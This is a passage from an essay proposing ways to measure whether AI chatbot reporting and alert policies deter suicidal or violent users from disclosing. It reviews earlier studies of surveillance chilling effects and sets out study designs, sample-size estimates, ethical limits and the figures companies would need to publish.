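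The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the view counts cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The figures for all of Wikipedia include phones, so they are a poor guide to how desktop views would otherwise have changed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn readers to articles on terrorism that spring, so part of the June drop may have been a return to normal. A chilling effect is still the most natural explanation for some of the drop, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

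Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had a better comparison. They followed 282 search terms in 11 countries through 2013, using weekly data from Google Trends. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, among other things. In simplified form, the model is

search index = β(sensitivity × after June 2013) + term effect + country effect + week effect + error

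The week effect removes changes common to all searches, so β measures how searches for sensitive terms changed relative to searches for ordinary ones. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the revelations had come in June 2012, so the fall was probably not seasonal.

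The size of this effect is uncertain too. Penney, citing the same research, puts it at 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes an earlier version of the research in which searches fell slightly in the US and not elsewhere. It calls a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration". The 2015 version found falls abroad as well. Google Trends gives only a relative index, so it can't show how many searches disappeared. The terms rated "above average" also include some fairly harmless ones, since the average rating was 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5.

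Some people may have moved to a private search engine. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo handled only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are a tiny share of all searches, so a small rival could have taken many of them. A small private chatbot could likewise attract a large share of suicidal users without noticeably reducing ChatGPT's market share.

Other evidence suggests that the public soon lost interest. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that searches for "privacy" on Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. American use of Tor, a network for browsing anonymously, rose by up to 10% for a few weeks. This does not contradict the other two studies, because Preibusch measured whether people sought protection, and learning to use Tor takes effort that avoiding a search for "car bomb" does not.

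People's own accounts suggest a larger reaction. Nearly two years later, *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Rainie and Madden, 2015) reported that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes and that a quarter of those had changed how they used technology. That is about 22% of all adults, but the changes were self-reported and could be as small as a new password.

### Before and after an arrest

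The same method would work for AI assistants, and the Florida arrest in September 2026 gives a clear date. Anthropic could count daily disclosures to Claude for several months before and after it. For comparison, it could count conversations about insomnia or divorce, which involve distress but nothing a company would report. It should choose those topics before looking at the data, because Penney's results show how much the choice can matter.

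ChatGPT would be a worse comparison because its users read the same news. If they became careful too, comparing the two services would hide the effect.

It would be useful to compare violent and suicidal disclosures to ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it refers threats against other people to the police but does not refer self-harm. A drop in only violent disclosures after an arrest would suggest that users understand the rule. If suicidal disclosures also fell, the rule would be deterring people it doesn't cover.

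Arrests and policy announcements usually coincide with other events that could affect what users disclose. OpenAI published its August 2025 notice in the same week that the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company, and a mass shooting changes how people talk about guns regardless of what the company does next. A study of a single event can't separate these influences, so researchers would need to study several arrests and announcements, and should expect the effect to vary across them.

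Researchers should also count what people remove. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, a 2025 paper, uses a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong to illustrate how many forms self-censorship can take. In that study, users deleted or restricted their accounts, took down old posts and moved away from political topics after a new national security law. AI users might delete old conversations or switch off chat history, and a company could count both.

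### Introducing a rule in stages

If a company introduces alerts in some countries first, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosure in countries with and without alerts. Suppose the share of at-risk users who disclose falls from 40% to 34% in the first country to get alerts, and from 40% to 38% in a country that doesn't have them yet. The estimated effect is a fall of four percentage points, the difference between the six-point and two-point falls. As more countries get alerts, each should be compared only with those that don't have them yet, since the effect in earlier countries may still be growing. The company should also choose the order of countries at random. Otherwise it may start where it has just had a scandal, which could itself affect disclosure.

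A study that compares disclosure rates between countries with different policies needs more than a few countries, even if it covers millions of users. With only two, a local event such as a celebrity's suicide could produce the whole difference in disclosure.

Age limits allow another comparison, known as a regression discontinuity. If parental alerts stop at 18, users a month under 18 should otherwise resemble users a month over, so a sudden rise in disclosure at 18 would suggest that the alerts had been deterring teenagers. This method would provide little evidence about 14-year-olds, and it would miss teenagers who had already given a false age to avoid the alerts.

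### Randomising what users are told

Randomly assigning users to different notices avoids most of these problems. The company applies the same reporting rule to everyone and varies only the notice that describes it. If users who see a plain notice disclose less than users who see the usual terms, the notice caused the difference.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy issue. The chatbot shifted their opinions by about 13 points whether or not they were told it was an AI. Also telling them that it was trying to persuade them, and how, cut the shift to 6.3 points. A vague notice may therefore have no effect where a specific one has a large effect, so a trial of reporting notices should ideally test both.

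In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute from their lives with a flattering chatbot while shown one of three banners or none. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Similarly, a study that only asked users whether a reporting notice worried them could find a chilling effect even if the notice didn't change what they typed.

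Researchers could also vary whether users are identifiable, as the army surveys did when they asked soldiers the same question with and without their names. Some participants would log in under their legal names and others with a random code. Combining this with the notice would help to separate embarrassment from fear of a report. With invented results:

| Share who disclose | Usual terms | Reporting notice |
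|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 50% | 48% |
| Named | 42% | 32% |

Being named lowers disclosure by eight points even without the notice, probably because of embarrassment or a general worry about privacy. The notice lowers disclosure by two points among anonymous users and ten among named users. The difference between those two effects, eight points, is the best estimate of how much people hold back because a report could reach them personally. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

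### Questions that protect the person answering

Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a chatbot may hide them from a survey too. Two methods let researchers estimate how common a secret is without learning who has it.

In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four ordinary statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one: "I have hidden suicidal thoughts from a chatbot because of who might find out". The estimate is

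share with the secret = average count on the longer list − average count on the shorter list

If the averages are 1.90 and 1.70, the estimate is 20%. This works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others. The researchers must also choose other statements that are rarely all true of the same person, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that the extra statement is true of them.

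In randomised response, each person secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" may come from the die, so it gives nobody away. A sixth of all respondents say "yes" because of the die and four-sixths answer truthfully, so

share with the secret = (share answering "yes" − 1/6) ÷ 4/6

If 30% say "yes", the estimate is again 20%. The protection makes both methods less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a true figure of 20%, the results would look roughly like this, assuming a standard deviation of one item for the list counts:

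| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Direct question, if everyone is honest | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| Randomised response | 16% to 24% |
| List experiment | 8% to 32% |

The list experiment needs about 25 times as many people as a direct question answered honestly. Randomised response needs only three times as many, but some respondents will distrust the die or refuse to say "yes" when the roll requires it. Both methods suit surveys about chatbots, but neither can measure what people tell the chatbot itself.

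### Following the people who leave

A company can't tell from its records whether a user has switched to another chatbot or stopped disclosing suicidal thoughts. Researchers would have to recruit people before an escalation or reporting policy changed and interview the same people afterwards, whichever chatbot they now used. They would mainly ask which assistants participants had used in the past month and whom they had told about suicidal thoughts, including friends and doctors.

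The interviewers should wait until the end to ask whether a reporting policy changed anything, because the question itself could make people careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, several students said the study and its privacy panel had made them more cautious about what they typed into chatbots. One had begun removing or faking private details.

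Survey dropout is another problem, because people who leave a chatbot out of fear may also avoid researchers. Suppose 850 of 1,000 participants reply and 60% of them have told someone. The true share could be anywhere from 51%, if none of the missing people have, to 66%, if all of them have. With a range that wide, a study could easily miss a modest effect.

No single method captures every way people respond. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, who study how people censor themselves when companies collect their data, combine focus groups, a repeated survey, an online experiment and a field experiment. Penney followed his Wikipedia study with a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, described in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). The survey suggested that women and young people may be more easily deterred, which traffic data could not have shown. However, respondents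 were reacting only to hypothetical situations.

### How many people a study needs

Let *p*₁ be the share who disclose under the usual terms and *p*₂ the share who disclose under the notice. At the usual 5% significance level, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the cut-offs for 5% significance and 80% power. The answer depends enormously on whom the researchers study:

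| Fall in disclosure | People per group, among all users (0.15% disclose) | People per group, among users at risk (40% disclose) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 million | 9,300 |
| 10% | 990,000 | 2,300 |
| 25% | 146,000 | 350 |
| One third | 78,000 | 190 |

Only OpenAI could run the version with 990,000 people per group, which would take about a quarter of one per cent of the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025. Outside researchers could manage 2,300 people per group, but if one adult in twenty has had recent suicidal thoughts, they would have to screen about 92,000 people to fill both groups. The 40% figure is also a guess, which a pilot study should check.

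These numbers hold only if everyone reads and understands the notice. If only half do, a 10% fall among them becomes a 5% fall in the whole group, and a study of at-risk users needs 9,300 people per group instead of 2,300. If only one in five do, it needs about 25 times as many people as it would if everyone did. A company that tests a notice few people read will probably find no effect, even if the notice would deter users who understood it.

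No trial of this kind could feasibly measure an effect on deaths. To detect a 10% rise in a death rate of 0.3% a year, researchers would have to follow two groups for a year, each with about 550,000 people who had seriously considered suicide.

### Is it right to randomise a safety measure?

No ethics committee should approve an experiment that randomly decides whether a company calls the police when a user describes a plan to shoot a colleague. The colleague would be part of the experiment without having agreed to it, and the company would already know about the danger.

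Companies already introduce reporting rules for all users at once, without a comparison group. A rule that stops suicidal people from disclosing their risk harms them as much as a badly designed trial would, but without a comparison group nobody finds out. That is a good reason to test the rules, but it doesn't justify withholding a rescue in a trial.

A trial that varies only the notice about who may read users' conversations avoids the worst of the conflict, because the company responds to danger in the same way in both groups and nobody learns less than users learn today. A clear notice might still deter some users from disclosing a risk when the chatbot would have helped them, but the notice is true, and users have a right to know who may read their words. Keeping the other group poorly informed for long would be harder to defend, so the trial should be short and everyone should get the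 full explanation when it ends.

Every notice must also be true. In the experiment with the animated interviewer, researchers could mislead participants about who was controlling it because nothing the participants said could lead to an arrest. A company that promised privacy while its staff could still call the police would be tricking users into disclosures that could get them arrested.

Researchers must be ready to act if a participant tells them that she has taken an overdose. They need an emergency rule and must explain it in the consent form, which may make people in both groups more guarded. Anonymous methods reduce participants' fear of disclosing risk, but they also leave researchers unable to send help, so every participant should receive crisis resources. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if suicide attempts rise in either group.

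### The figures companies would have to publish

Without a company's help, outsiders can't separate the four factors behind a fall in flags. They would need the following figures each month, by country and age group:

| Figure | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Active users | To distinguish people who leave from people who say less |
| Users flagged for suicide and for violence, separately | To see whether a rule about one affects the other |
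| Share of flags that are correct, and share of disclosures the detector catches | To turn flags into disclosures |
| Dates of changes to models, detectors and notices | To rule out other causes of a sudden change |
| Human reviews, alerts, police referrals and mistaken referrals | To calculate a user's real chance of being reported |
| Deleted conversations and closed accounts | To detect people covering their tracks |

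Researchers could then estimate disclosures directly:

disclosures = flags × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of disclosures detected

If a company flags 120,000 users and 80% of the flags are correct, it has identified 96,000 people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. If its detector catches 80% of disclosures, then 120,000 people disclosed in total. The number of at-risk people who use the service would have to come from an independent survey. If that number is 300,000, then *d*, the share of them who disclosed, is 40%.

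The hardest figure to produce is the share of disclosures the detector catches, because people would have to read conversations that nobody flagged. A company could ask users to donate their conversations for this purpose. It could also round small numbers to protect individuals, and publish a month late to make the figures less useful to anyone trying to evade the detector. The count of police notifications in Canada's Bill C-34 would be only one of these figures.

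### The study to run first

A university should recruit about 4,600 adults who have had suicidal thoughts in the past month and already use the same AI assistant. It would describe the project to them as a study of chatbots and wellbeing, and give everyone crisis resources. The company that runs the assistant would then randomly assign each person either to keep the usual terms or to see a plain notice of who may read flagged conversations and when the company may contact a relative or the police. Both groups would answer a short question about what they had just read, to ensure that nearly everyone shown the notice took it in.

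A truthful notice from OpenAI would rule out police referrals for self-harm, so it might reassure suicidal users. Anthropic's broader terms would be a stronger test of deterrence.

The main outcome would be the share of each group who disclose suicidal thoughts to the assistant within four weeks. People who stop using it would count as not disclosing, so the measure would include both those who avoid the assistant and those who keep using it but withhold their thoughts. A detector on the company's servers would score the conversations so that no one on the research team had to read them. The researchers would test the detector on veiled hints beforehand and leave it unchanged during the study. A survey at the end would ask whether participants had told anyone else, to distinguish those who disclosed elsewhere from those who told no one.

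Before the trial begins, the researchers should publish the smallest effect they would consider important. A reasonable choice is a fall of four percentage points, from 40% to 36%. Without such a limit, a null result could mean only that the study was too small. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* set limits of this kind in advance, which allowed it to conclude that one of its notices made practically no difference.

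If 40% of both groups disclosed, the 95% interval for the difference between them would run from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 2.8. This would count against the claim that knowing about a reporting rule deters a tenth or more of the suicidal users who would otherwise disclose, because deterring a tenth would lower disclosure by four points. The conclusion would hold only if most people in the notice group could still say, four weeks later, that the company might call the police. Otherwise the trial would not have tested the effect of knowing about the rule.
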